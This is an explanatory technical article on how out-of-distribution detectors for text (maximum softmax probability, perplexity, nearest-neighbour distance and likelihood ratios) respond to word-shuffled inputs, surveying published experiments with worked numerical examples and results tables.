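# Word-order shuffling as a test of out-of-distribution detectors for text

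## What the shuffling test asks of a detector

An out-of-distribution detector is software that flags inputs unlike the ones a machine-learning model learned from. Word-order shuffling tests these detectors on text. A researcher takes sentences like those the model learned from, puts their words into random order and checks whether the detector flags the result. Shuffling keeps every word but breaks up the sentence, so the outcome gives some information about whether the detector depends on the words themselves or on how they are arranged.

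Suppose a company uses a classifier to sort news headlines into politics, sport and business. The classifier learned from thousands of labelled headlines and does well on similar ones, but if it receives a headline about astronomy, it has to assign one of its three labels. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, trace this kind of failure to the closed-world assumption, the premise that the inputs a model meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, describe the usual remedy for a document-processing business. A detector checks each input, lets familiar ones through for automatic processing and sends the rest to a human expert. The company gives up some automation to gain accuracy. The detector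 is of little use if it flags too few inputs, but flagging too many overwhelms the expert.

In-domain text comes from the same source and classes as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) text comes from outside the training distribution for any reason, such as a new subject, a change in style, or corruption of the input.

### Scores and thresholds

Arora, Huang and He (2021) state the task formally in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. The training data are pairs of an input x and a label y, drawn from a distribution p(x, y). Given a new input x′, the detector has to decide whether x′ also comes from p(x, y). Because p is unknown, the detector computes a score s(x′) for how in-domain the input looks, and flags the input when the score is below a chosen threshold γ.

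The oldest score still in common use is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability the classifier gives to its top label. If the headline classifier returns 0.90 for politics, 0.07 for business and 0.03 for sport, the score is 0.90. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

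However, the top-label probability is only a proxy for what the company wanted to know, which was whether the headline was of a familiar kind. It measures how strongly the classifier favored one label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises this objection to a family of detectors. Their scores measure whether an input produces unusual internal features or an unconfident prediction, not whether it belongs to the training distribution, and the paper argues that this leads to some errors that no tuning can remove. Scrambled headlines are useful for testing this difference because newspapers are unlikely to have printed them, even though every word in them is ordinary.

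Researchers grade detectors mostly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain it as the chance that a random example of one kind gets a higher score than a random example of the other. Suppose three in-domain headlines score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two OOD headlines score 0.70 and 0.40. The in-domain headline scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.60 against 0.70, so AUROC is five sixths, or 83%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%. A figure well under 50% means the detector tends to rank the two kinds in the wrong order.

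AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it is useful for comparing detectors with different scales but not much help in choosing a threshold. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) used it alongside the false positive rate at 95% true positives, which evaluates a detector at a specific threshold. "Positive" here means in-domain, so the rate is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set to pass 95% of in-domain inputs. If the threshold lets through 950 of 1,000 intact headlines and 700 of 1,000 scrambled ones, the rate is 70%. Lower is better, and a detector with random scores would get about 95%.

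Conventions differ between papers, which can confuse readers. Lang and colleagues score in the opposite direction, so a higher number means an input is more likely OOD. Arora and colleagues report a similar-sounding "false alarm rate at 95% recall", but they mean the share of in-domain inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD ones.

### Vocabulary, fluency and meaning

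A detector's score for an intact headline could depend on at least three properties: its vocabulary (the set of words in it), its fluency (how natural and grammatical the word sequence is, regardless of what it says), and its meaning. These vary together in everyday text, so a good result on ordinary test data does not show which one the detector is using.

Four versions of an invented headline help distinguish the properties that a detector's score might depend on. The table shows what an idealised detector would do if its score depended on only one property.

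| Version | Vocabulary only | Fluency only | Meaning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact: "Senate passes budget bill after all-night debate" | pass | pass | pass |
| Scrambled: "debate bill all-night Senate after budget passes" | pass | flag | flag |
| Reworded: "Having wrangled until dawn, legislators endorse fiscal blueprint" | flag, if such words are rare in the training headlines | pass | pass |
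| New subject: "Astronomers spot faint moon circling distant dwarf planet" | flag | pass | flag |

The scrambled row explains both the appeal of the shuffling test and its main weakness. A detector that passes the scramble has a score that leans on vocabulary, or at any rate does not lean hard enough on anything else to cross the threshold. A detector that flags the scramble could be reacting to broken grammar or to lost meaning, and the test cannot tell which. The new-subject headline separates those two, since it is perfectly fluent. But it brings new words along with its new content, so a vocabulary detector catches it as well. Only the reworded headline shows whether a detector will put up with strange words when the message is familiar. (In the literature's terms the new subject is a semantic shift, a change in the features that determine the label, while the rewording is closer to a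 background shift, a change in features such as style that do not.)

One entry in the table is less certain than it looks, because a person reading the scrambled version can probably still guess that the Senate did something about a budget, even though the exact statement is lost. A detector that judges meaning only coarsely, roughly by whether the text is about politics, would accept the scrambled version with some justification.

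Real detectors can also combine vocabulary and word order. A detector that uses only vocabulary is easy enough to build. Arora and colleagues trained one for comparison, giving it the words in each text without their order. But a score from a neural network that receives the words in sequence can depend mostly on vocabulary and a little on word order.

### Ways of scrambling a text

"Shuffled" covers several procedures, and they destroy different things.

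The simplest shuffle reorders the words within one sentence and keeps all of them. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, split a sentence at the spaces, recombined the pieces at random, left the final punctuation mark in place and drew again if the result matched the original. Their example turns "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?" Shuffling this way preserves the bag of words, meaning which words occur and how often, but not their order.

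A random shuffle can leave some adjacent words together by chance, so Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, reshuffled until no adjacent pair from the original remained. This shuffle is stricter than the one in *Out of Order*. The difference matters most in short sentences, where a single surviving pair such as "lung cancer" may give a classifier most of the information it needs.

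Pham and colleagues also kept such pairs on purpose, by cutting the sentence into chunks of two or three words and shuffling the chunks. With chunks of two, the question becomes "smoking marijuana lung cancer give you How can?" This keeps short phrases whole but breaks the grammar of the sentence. Comparing shuffles of one, two and three words shows how much a model gains from local word order as opposed to the structure of the whole sentence.

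Gupta and colleagues tried two methods that involve no chance, sorting a sentence's words alphabetically and reversing their order. Anyone who repeats either method will get the same result. Reversal also keeps each word next to the same neighbours, but on opposite sides.

Longer texts can be shuffled by word or by sentence. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, shuffled the words across entire documents, leaving a classifier with only the bag of words of a whole film review. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) detects machine-written text by how shuffling changes its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text, per token. It shuffles words only when the text is a single sentence. In anything longer, it reorders the sentences but keeps the words within each sentence in order, which disrupts the text much less.

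Pooled-word randomisation is also called shuffling, but it is a different operation. Baran and colleagues used it to build the randomised headlines in their benchmark. They pooled all the words in a news category and filled each fake headline from the pool, keeping the number of headlines and the length of each. A politics headline made this way might read "recount Iowa of tariffs leaked governor Tuesday" (an invented example), with seven words from seven different stories. This method preserves the category's general vocabulary but not the bag of words of any particular headline, so it changes which words appear together as well as their order. If a detector flags such a headline, the reason could be the missing grammar or the odd combination of subjects, and finding out which would require within-sentence shuffling.

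One rearrangement in *Out of Order* swaps only two nouns, producing "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" The words are the same and the syntax is mostly intact, but the question is now absurd. Of all these procedures, this one comes closest to changing only the meaning.

### Two meanings of "confidence"

Reports on this subject often state that confidence went up or down on scrambled text, and the sentence can have two opposite meanings.

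In one usage, confidence describes the classifier's label prediction, and Gupta and colleagues define it as the average probability of the predicted label. They hold that on meaningless input it should fall to about 1/N, where N is the number of labels, or one third for the headline sorter. If the classifier instead gives a scrambled headline a probability of 0.97 for politics, its confidence is high, the MSP score is also 0.97, and the detector accepts the headline as in-distribution.

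In the other usage, "confidence" describes the detector's flagging of OOD inputs. Baran and colleagues write that randomising the words of headlines from unfamiliar classes raised "the model confidence in detecting OOD examples". They mean that AUROC rose, so the detectors separated those headlines from in-domain text better than before. Confusingly, earlier in the paper they use "confidence" for the score that an input is in-domain, which must have tended to fall on those headlines.

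A rise in label confidence means the scrambled text was accepted, whereas a rise in detection confidence means it was caught. A reader who skims two abstracts without checking which kind of "confidence" each one means could get the result backwards. It is safest to use "confidence" only for the label probability and to report the detector's success as an AUROC.

### Does scrambled text need flagging?

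Text can be scrambled by accident, for instance when scanning software reads straight across two columns of print. Baran and colleagues say such inputs "should not be further processed by AI systems". Pham and colleagues likewise expect a system that understands language to choose a "reject" option if it has one, and otherwise to do no better than chance.

Schmaltz asked Phi-3.5, a small open-weight language model, whether each of 1,583 film reviews was positive, and admitted only answers with a probability of at least 95%. On intact reviews, 98% of the answers met that threshold, and 93% of those were right. With the words shuffled, 95% still met it, but only 60% of those matched the original review's label. The model called nearly all the shuffled reviews negative, so it was right on only 16% of the admitted ones that had been positive. With Mixtral, a larger model, about 98% of the answers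 on shuffled reviews met the threshold, and 67% of those were right. A business relying on that threshold would have had almost no warning that accuracy had fallen.

One can reasonably argue that a detector should accept a shuffled sentence that the classifier still labels correctly. If the classifier labels "debate bill all-night Senate after budget passes" as politics, sending it to a person wastes that person's time. Whether the detector should accept it depends on what the detector is for. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) distinguishes rejecting inputs the model would probably mislabel from rejecting inputs that lie outside the source distribution. Accepting a shuffled sentence that keeps its correct label is an error only under the second aim. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022), which is about images,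 favors keeping any input on which the model's prediction meets human expectations.

Schmaltz's results give this reply some support. A small classifier trained on Phi-3.5's internal states, with the same 95% threshold, admitted a quarter of the shuffled reviews and correctly classified 97% of those it admitted, so it is unclear what harm admitting them did. Schmaltz's proposed method, which also takes into account how close an input is to correctly labelled training examples, admitted almost none of the shuffled reviews. Whether that is an improvement depends on which of the two jobs the detector is meant to do.

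But the reply only works where shuffling doesn't change the correct label, which depends on the task. Topic and sentiment labels often stay correct. When the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Gupta and colleagues argue that no label is correct once the words of the second sentence are shuffled, since there is no longer a sentence to judge. Schmaltz decided this separately for each task, keeping the original labels for shuffled reviews and marking every shuffled factual statement as false.

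For a headline sorter, the reply seems mostly right, as long as someone has checked that the labels survive shuffling. It gets weaker as mistakes become more serious. Arora and colleagues make the general case for abstaining in healthcare, where a wrong prediction can do far more harm than taking a few minutes of an expert's time.

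## How classifier-based and likelihood-based detectors treat word order

Most detectors for text compute their score from either a classifier or a language model. A classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of each label given the text. A language model estimates p(x), the probability of the text, by predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Shuffling the words of a headline can leave the label probabilities almost unchanged while greatly lowering the probability of the text.

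### Why label probabilities need not depend on word order

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, by Arora and colleagues, divides the features of a text into semantic features, S, whose distribution depends on the label y, and background features, B, whose distribution does not. That is, p(S | y) differs from p(S), whereas p(B | y) = p(B) for every label y. In film reviews, semantic features include words like "best" and "beautifully", which appear mostly in praise, while background features include words like "movie", which reviewers use in praise and complaint alike. The paper also assumes that the two parts are independent, so a text x has probability p(x) = p(S) × p(B).

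Bayes' rule then gives the label probabilities:

p(y | x) = p(S | y) × p(B | y) × p(y) / (p(S) × p(B))

Because p(B | y) equals p(B), those two terms cancel:

p(y | x) = p(S | y) × p(y) / p(S)

The background part has dropped out. However strange the background of a text becomes, a perfect classifier returns the same label probabilities as long as S stays the same. The probability of the text, p(S) × p(B), keeps both factors and falls when either part becomes unusual. (Splitting p(x | y) into two factors also requires S and B to be independent within each label, which the paper takes for granted.)

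Word order can act as a background feature, though Arora and colleagues do not discuss it as one. A sentence can be described by its bag of words, W, and the order of those words, O. If the words almost fix the label, then p(y | W, O) is close to p(y | W), so every ordering of the same words gets nearly the same label probabilities and nearly the same top-label probability, or MSP. Order is not independent of the words, since the words determine which orders are grammatical, but the argument requires only the weaker condition that order adds nothing about the label once the words are known.

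A topic classifier can probably ignore word order almost entirely, since "Senate", "budget" and "bill" suggest politics in any order. Word order matters for a task that depends on who did what to whom, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words.

The algebra describes the true probabilities, which a trained network only approximates, and only where it had training examples. Scrambled headlines lie outside that region, so training does little to constrain the network's output on them. The network could give them flat probabilities or extreme ones. The derivation shows that a classifier can be highly accurate without its output depending on word order, but experiments are needed to determine whether real classifiers behave this way.

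### The scores and a sentence that gains confidence

The table gives four common scores. A classifier with n labels computes a raw number called a logit for each label, z₁ to zₙ, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The term h(x) is the list of internal features that a network computes for text x.

| Score | Formula | Looks in-domain when |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | largest value of exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)) | high |
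| Energy score | log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)) | high |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | distance from h(x) to the features of the k-th closest training text | low |
| Perplexity | exp(−average of log p(token given the earlier tokens)) | low |

MSP depends only on the differences between logits, whereas the energy score also depends on their overall level. Adding 5 to every logit leaves MSP unchanged and raises the energy score by 5. But both scores are computed only from the logits, so shuffling the words can't change either score if it doesn't change the logits. Nearest-neighbour distance uses features from inside the network, which can contain information that the logits lack.

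A constructed example shows how shuffling can raise MSP when it should lower it. Suppose a sentiment classifier scores how positive a review is by adding +2 for "good", +2.5 for "great" and −3 when "not" comes directly before "good". Other words add nothing. The review "This film is not good, it is great" scores 2 − 3 + 2.5 = 1.5, which the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), converts to a probability of 0.82 for "positive".

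Shuffling the words into "great it film good is not this is" removes the pair "not good" and its contribution of −3, so the total rises to 4.5 and the probability to 0.99. A detector using MSP would rate the scramble as more in-domain than the original sentence. A detector using the energy score would make the same error, because the score rises from 1.70 to 4.51 when the total is the logit for "positive" and zero is the logit for "negative".

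Shuffling could lower confidence for a different sentence. If "good" counts +2 and the phrase "must see" counts another +2, the intact review gets 0.98 and the shuffled one gets 0.88 because the phrase is broken up. In this toy classifier, shuffling raises confidence when the phrases it breaks up opposed the single words and lowers it when they agreed. Shuffling may therefore move MSP in different directions for different texts or tasks.

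### What perplexity does with the same scramble

Perplexity averages over tokens, so long texts don't look improbable just because they are long. Arora and colleagues also tried the raw log-probability, which sums over tokens. With long film reviews as the in-domain text and short ones as OOD, its AUROC was close to zero, because a full paragraph almost always has a lower log-probability than a sentence or two. They used the reciprocal of perplexity as their detector score, so that a higher score means the text is more in-domain.

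Suppose a language model gives the five tokens of an ordinary headline probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.0001, and perplexity is one over its fifth root, about 6.3. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about six equally likely tokens at each step. If scrambling the headline lowers each token's probability to 0.001, perplexity rises to 1,000. A fluent headline on a subject absent from the training data, with a probability of 0.05 for each token, would have a perplexity of 20.

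The scramble has by far the highest score of the three, although it contains only familiar words. The new subject, which many businesses most want to catch, scores much closer to ordinary text. A threshold of 100 would flag the scramble but miss the new subject. A threshold of 10 would flag both, but it would also flag many genuine headlines if their perplexities vary as much as those of the human-written news articles scored in *Luminol-AIDetect*, which ranged from about 4 to 31.

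### Tests on new classes and new sources

Arora and colleagues first tried both approaches on artificial data with known true probabilities. Each example was a list of 200 numbers from one of two equally common classes, and only the semantic numbers differed between the classes. The best possible classifier therefore puts zero weight on every background number. When they shifted the semantic numbers, label confidence generally separated the OOD examples better than the true density did. When they shifted the background numbers instead, label confidence did not improve as the shifts grew, while the density detector did better when the shifts were large. Label confidence was bound to fail on background shifts because of the zero weights, so the simulation is more an illustration of the derivation than a test of it.

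The test used 14 pairs of English datasets. For MSP, the researchers took RoBERTa, a pretrained network with 110 million parameters, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on the labelled in-domain texts. For perplexity, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model of about the same size, on the same texts. Their bag-of-words detector, which they called an oracle, had the advantage of training on 80% of the test data, with each text labelled as in-domain or OOD.

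The table shows eight of the pairs, with AUROC in percent. SST-2 contains short extracts from film reviews, IMDB contains full film reviews, and Yelp contains business reviews. In SNLI, MNLI and RTE, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| In-domain text | OOD text | Main shift | Perplexity | MSP | Bag-of-words oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five most common news classes | 36 other news classes | semantic | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.0 |
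| Four classes of Wikipedia text | ten other classes | semantic | 75.4 | 88.8 | 99.6 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | background | 97.9 | 66.2 | 100.0 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | background | 98.7 | 57.5 | 99.8 |
| IMDB | Yelp | background | 77.9 | 67.1 | 100.0 |
| SNLI | MNLI | background | 96.7 | 75.6 | 99.7 |
| RTE | SNLI | background | 81.2 | 45.1 | 99.7 |
| MNLI | RTE | background | 68.0 | 76.5 | 96.7 |

MSP did better on both semantic shifts. Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts, all except MNLI against RTE. Perplexity also did better on 20 further pairings of genres within MNLI, such as fiction against government reports. It scored between 61% and 93% on these, while MSP scored between 45% and 59%, which is near guessing.

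MSP's failure in many of these cases is understandable, because the classifier was still accurate. The classifier trained on SST-2 labelled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, a slightly higher share than on SST-2 itself. A well-calibrated classifier should be confident on text that it labels correctly. The same dispute arose in the previous section over scrambled text that keeps its label, but here the reviews are fluent.

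Perplexity's results in the table may reflect differences in vocabulary rather than changes in fluency or style. The detector in the oracle column had no access to word order, yet it separated the background pairs almost perfectly once it had seen both sides, so their vocabulary differed enough for a language model to react to. Yelp reviewers write about plumbers and noodles, which are improbable words for a model trained on film reviews, even in a fluent sentence. These experiments show that perplexity responds to things that MSP misses, but they don't show how much of that response is to word order.

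The news result is also odd, because MSP beat the oracle by seven points even though the oracle was supposed to be an upper bound. Counting words was evidently not the best way to separate the old news classes from the new ones, even with labelled examples of both. Pretraining gives RoBERTa knowledge of how words relate, which a simple bag-of-words model lacks.

Arora and colleagues also varied each kind of shift separately. They added between 25 and 200 words of unrelated text to SST-2 reviews, using encyclopedia text for the in-domain set and online comments for the OOD set. Perplexity was more sensitive than MSP to the amount of added text. MSP was more sensitive than perplexity when they moved news classes from the in-domain set to the OOD set, ten at a time.

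One result does not fit the theory neatly. When the researchers replaced RoBERTa with a version three times larger, MSP became much better at distinguishing Yelp reviews from IMDB reviews and closed the gap with perplexity. They suggest that the larger network retains some background features. If so, a larger classifier might also respond more to word order, even when its task does not depend on it.

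### Word order inside a classifier's features

*Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared more detectors on eight dataset pairs, four dominated by each kind of shift. The nearest-neighbour detector used features from RoBERTa both before and after fine-tuning. The figures are average AUROC in percent.

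| Score | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 65.5 | 77.8 |
| Energy score | 64.9 | 78.6 |
| Perplexity | 74.3 | 61.0 |
| Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned features | 72.6 | 89.5 |
| Nearest neighbour, pretrained features | 92.7 | 78.7 |

The energy score behaved almost exactly like MSP, as expected, since both are functions of the same logits. The nearest-neighbour results are more informative because only the features differed between the two rows. Fine-tuning improved the detection of new classes by 11 points but lowered the detection of background shift by 20 points.

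Chen and colleagues ran probes at successive stages of training on SST-2 to find out what fine-tuning had removed. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from the network's features. One probe tested for sentence length and another for "bigram shift", which is whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As training went on, accuracy on sentiment rose, while accuracy on both probes and the detector's AUROC on IMDB reviews fell.

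The bigram-shift result is about as close as this literature comes to showing a classifier's features losing information about word order, but it doesn't show that this loss caused the drop in detection. SST-2 sentences average 19 tokens and IMDB reviews average 230, so the loss of information about length could account for most of the drop. Chen and colleagues do have some evidence that the cause is the loss of pretrained features in general. They trained the output layer first and the rest of the network afterwards, which is meant to disturb those features less. They used a detector that measured distance to the centre of each class and was set to accept 95% of in-domain texts. The share of background-shifted texts it accepted fell from 81% to 60%, compared with only 30% when the pretrained features were left untouched.

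The category "classifier-based detector" is too broad to predict how a detector will respond to shuffling. A detector that uses the logits, or features fine-tuned for topic, is likely to be insensitive to word order. Pretrained features still contain information about swapped words, but that information may not change the detector's distance score by much.

### Repetition and other ways to get a low perplexity

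Perplexity measures predictability, and text can be predictable without being fluent. Arora and colleagues observed this with challenge datasets that other researchers had built to expose weaknesses in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. One dataset appends "and true is true" five times to the first sentence of each pair, which any reader would find strange. Perplexity had an AUROC of only 19.6% on it, so the padded texts usually scored as more in-domain than the normal ones, because the phrase is easy to predict once it has appeared a couple of times.

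Other challenge sets produced the same reversal without any padding. In one, the second sentence copies most of the first but replaces a word with its opposite. Perplexity scored 4.5% on this set because the copied words are easy to predict. MSP scored 55.3%, close to chance.

Perplexity also has trouble detecting small errors. Its AUROC was 43.9% on a set with spelling mistakes in one word of the first sentence. One plausible reason is that perplexity averages over all the tokens in a text. If a 30-token text has a perplexity of 20 and one token's probability drops from 0.05 to 0.0001, the perplexity rises only to about 25, even though that token has become 500 times less likely. The effect of moving two words in a long sentence could easily be smaller than the normal variation between texts, whereas a full shuffle disturbs nearly every token.

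Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, compared perplexity with fluency while studying ways to push a language model towards a topic or away from toxic language. Researchers in this field commonly use perplexity to check that the output still reads well. A larger language model graded the fluency of each text from 0 to 2, and its grades agreed reasonably well with those of human raters on about 1,200 samples. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was zero.

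The paper's examples make the result easy to believe. A text that mostly repeats "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.29, while the grammatical question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had a perplexity of 50.31. The question is short, which gives the model little context, and it uses a word where few people would expect it.

This doesn't show that perplexity would miss a scramble, because the disfluent texts in Macocco and colleagues' data suffered largely from repetition, which lowers perplexity, while random word order should raise it. In their data, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words tracked fluency best, with a correlation of 0.81. That ratio is the same for a sentence and its scramble, so it would be useless on shuffled text. Describing what perplexity measures as "fluency" therefore requires some care.

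### When the model scores its own output

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) were more critical of perplexity in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They trained one model to summarise BBC articles and another to translate from English to French, then gave them text from other sources. The perplexities for in-domain and OOD text overlapped heavily. On news from CNN and the Daily Mail, AUROC was 42.4%, which means these articles tended to have slightly lower perplexity than the BBC's own. Conversations on web forums were easier to detect, at 80.0%. In translation, perplexity did worse than guessing on legal, medical and software texts and on film subtitles.

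But their perplexity measures how predictable the model's own summary or translation is, given the input, so it is a different quantity from the perplexity in the previous experiments. Ren, Luo and colleagues compare it to MSP, since both measure how much probability a model assigns to its own answer. A summariser could produce a predictable sentence about almost any article, presumably including a scrambled one. So these results are evidence against output perplexity as a detector, but they have little bearing on a language model that scores the input.

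Their proposed alternative measures how far a text's averaged internal features lie from those of the training data, and subtracts the distance to general web text. It raised AUROC on the CNN and Daily Mail articles to 95.8% when applied to the features of the summaries. But every method, including this one, did badly on legal texts. The legal texts also shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did. The researchers suggest that this surface similarity contributed to the failure, so a distance in feature space can evidently depend on vocabulary too.

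### Likelihood ratios

If common background features distort a text's probability, one remedy is to estimate their contribution and divide it out. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) developed this idea in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* to flag genomes from bacteria that were unknown at training time. Bacterial genomes are long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. A model trained on known bacteria gave genomes from known and unknown bacteria such similar probabilities that AUROC was only 62.6%.

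The probability depended heavily on the share of letters in a sequence that are G or C. Like a bag of words, this share doesn't depend on order, so shuffling the letters would not change it. A likelihood-based detector can therefore rely on composition too, even though its model reads the letters in order.

The remedy uses a second model, trained on a corrupted copy of the same data. The corruption is supposed to destroy the meaningful patterns and preserve the general statistics. The score is then

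LLR(x) = log p(x under the main model) − log p(x under the background model)

If both models capture the background equally well, its contribution cancels and the difference reflects only the patterns that the corruption destroyed. Ren, Liu and colleagues corrupted the training sequences by randomly replacing letters, usually 10% to 20% of them.

Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) extended the likelihood-ratio method to text in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, to detect requests that a digital assistant has no function for. They replaced words instead of letters, giving each word a fixed chance of replacement. They drew the new word from the vocabulary uniformly, in proportion to its frequency, or in proportion to the square root of its frequency. The ratio matched or beat the older methods on all their datasets, and they found that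 likelihood alone did not separate supported requests from unsupported ones well.

They also built a classifier that models p(x | y), the probability of the words given the label, instead of p(y | x). Summing p(x | y) × p(y) over all labels gives a probability for the whole text. This approach uses the labels without discarding background features, so in principle the score still depends on word order.

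Neither paper used reordering to corrupt its background data. Ren, Liu and colleagues expected other kinds of noise to have a similar effect, but the choice of noise matters a good deal for word order, because the ratio removes whatever the two models have in common. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, 2024) uses the original pretrained language model, rather than one trained on corrupted data, as the background for its fine-tuned version. This is convenient because both models are often already available, and the evaluation covers new subjects, spam and out-of-place questions. But both models learned from text in normal order, so both should assign scrambled text a low probability, and the penalty may cancel in the ratio.

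The next table extends the earlier example with invented figures. The ratio is the background model's perplexity divided by the main model's, which is the same comparison per token. Text with a higher ratio looks more in-domain.

| | Ordinary headline | Scrambled headline | New subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, main model | 6.3 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Perplexity, pretrained background | 12.6 | 1,000 | 16 |
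| Ratio | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Perplexity, background trained on corrupted text | 25.2 | 300 | 30 |
| Ratio | 4.0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

With the pretrained background model, the text on a new subject scores as the most suspicious and the scrambled text scores closer to normal, the reverse of the perplexity result. If the background model was trained on corrupted sentences, so that disorder lowers its likelihoods less than the main model's, the scrambled text is again the most suspicious. Real figures could differ a lot, but the example shows that calling a detector "likelihood-based" doesn't settle how it will respond to shuffling. Training the background model on shuffled sentences would be the obvious way to cancel the effect of vocabulary and keep that of word order.

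### Has anyone tried perplexity on scrambled in-domain text?

No one appears to have published an AUROC for a perplexity detector on in-domain sentences with their words shuffled, perhaps partly because researchers consider the case too easy. When Gangal and colleagues commissioned about 4,600 OOD requests, they told the writers to keep them grammatical and sensible, so that gibberish wouldn't make the task trivial. That is a reasonable way to build a benchmark for new content, but it doesn't test whether gibberish is in fact easy to detect.

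*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) gave GPT-2 stretches of seven tokens from web text and compared the probabilities of all 5,040 possible orders. The true order was the most probable 83% of the time, which is strong evidence that a language model's probability responds to order when the words stay fixed. A detector has a harder task because it has to compare a scrambled sentence with other intact sentences, some of them full of rare words, rather than with the intact version of the same sentence.

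In the same experiment, however, when the order of the last seven tokens was withheld, averaging over the possible orders lowered GPT-2's next-word accuracy by only about 2%. The paper concludes that the bag of tokens carries almost as much information as the ordered sequence. Word order can therefore greatly affect the probability of a text while barely affecting a prediction based on that text, and perplexity and MSP differ in the same way.

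*Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) measured perplexity on sentences scrambled in several ways. It used masked language models, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides, so the researchers hid each word in turn and averaged the log-probabilities. A model trained on normal text had its lowest perplexity on normal text. Models trained on text with its two-, three- or four-word chunks shuffled had their lowest perplexity on text scrambled in the same way, but a model trained on individually shuffled words did not follow this pattern. Perplexity therefore reflects how well a text's word order matches the training data, whether or not that order is grammatical. This is the right behaviour for an OOD detector, and another reason to be careful about calling the measured property fluency.

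The most recent figures come from *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), the detector of machine-written text introduced in the previous section. It shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, or the words if the paragraph has only one sentence, even in a long article. Shuffling raised average perplexity from 4.4 to 66.0 for machine-written news, but only from 13.0 to 16.7 for human-written news, which came as single paragraphs of about 19 sentences.

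The paper attributes such gaps to a structural fragility in text that language models generate token by token. The way the data was divided into paragraphs suggests a simpler explanation for much of the gap in news. The machine-written articles had nearly ten paragraphs each, and GPT-3's paragraphs averaged barely more than one sentence, so the procedure shuffled words in many of the machine-written paragraphs but only sentences in the human ones. In scientific abstracts, where GPT-3 also wrote mostly single paragraphs, the gap nearly vanished. The average ratio of shuffled to original perplexity was only 0.11 higher for GPT-3's text than for human text, compared with 39 higher in news. The difference in abstracts was significant in a test of averages but not in a rank-based test, although it was significant in both tests when GPT-2 computed the perplexities.

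If that reading is right, the experiment accidentally compares two kinds of shuffle. Reordering whole sentences raised the perplexity of human news by about 30%. Assuming normal distributions, the reported averages and spreads imply that a perplexity detector would separate these articles from intact ones with an AUROC of roughly 77%. Shuffling that often reordered individual words multiplied perplexity by about 15 on average, enough to put a typical human article far outside the range of intact ones. A plain perplexity detector would therefore probably catch long documents with fully shuffled words almost every time.

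Perplexity is a less certain test for single headlines. A headline has only a handful of tokens, so an unusual name or an odd juxtaposition can push the perplexity of an intact one very high, as it did for the question about the carrot. A scrambled headline made of common words might therefore be hard to distinguish by perplexity from the strangest genuine ones.

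## Eight detectors tested on randomised news headlines

The benchmark by Baran and colleagues is the closest thing to a direct test of detectors on scrambled in-domain text. They tried eight detectors on a news classifier, and most did only slightly better than guessing at telling randomised headlines from real ones in the same categories.

Baran and colleagues used pooled-word randomisation, so their experiment can't show how detectors respond to word order alone. The result is easy to misdescribe, partly because the abstract mentions "randomly shuffled word order within in domain texts", which suggests that each headline kept its own words.

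### The classifier, the headlines and the detectors

The dataset contains about 210,000 headlines that HuffPost published between 2012 and 2022. Baran and colleagues merged similar classes to reduce the number from 42 to 17. They used the seven largest as the in-domain set, NC/I, and the other ten as the new classes, NC/O. Headlines in both sets average about ten words.

The classifier was RoBERTa-base, the same pretrained network that Arora and colleagues used, with a classification layer on top. Baran and colleagues fine-tuned it on 66,223 in-domain headlines and kept 39,688 for testing. They trained it with five random seeds and averaged the results. Accuracy on the intact test headlines was 82.4%. The error rate makes detection harder, because a genuine headline that the classifier cannot classify confidently can score as low as a fake one.

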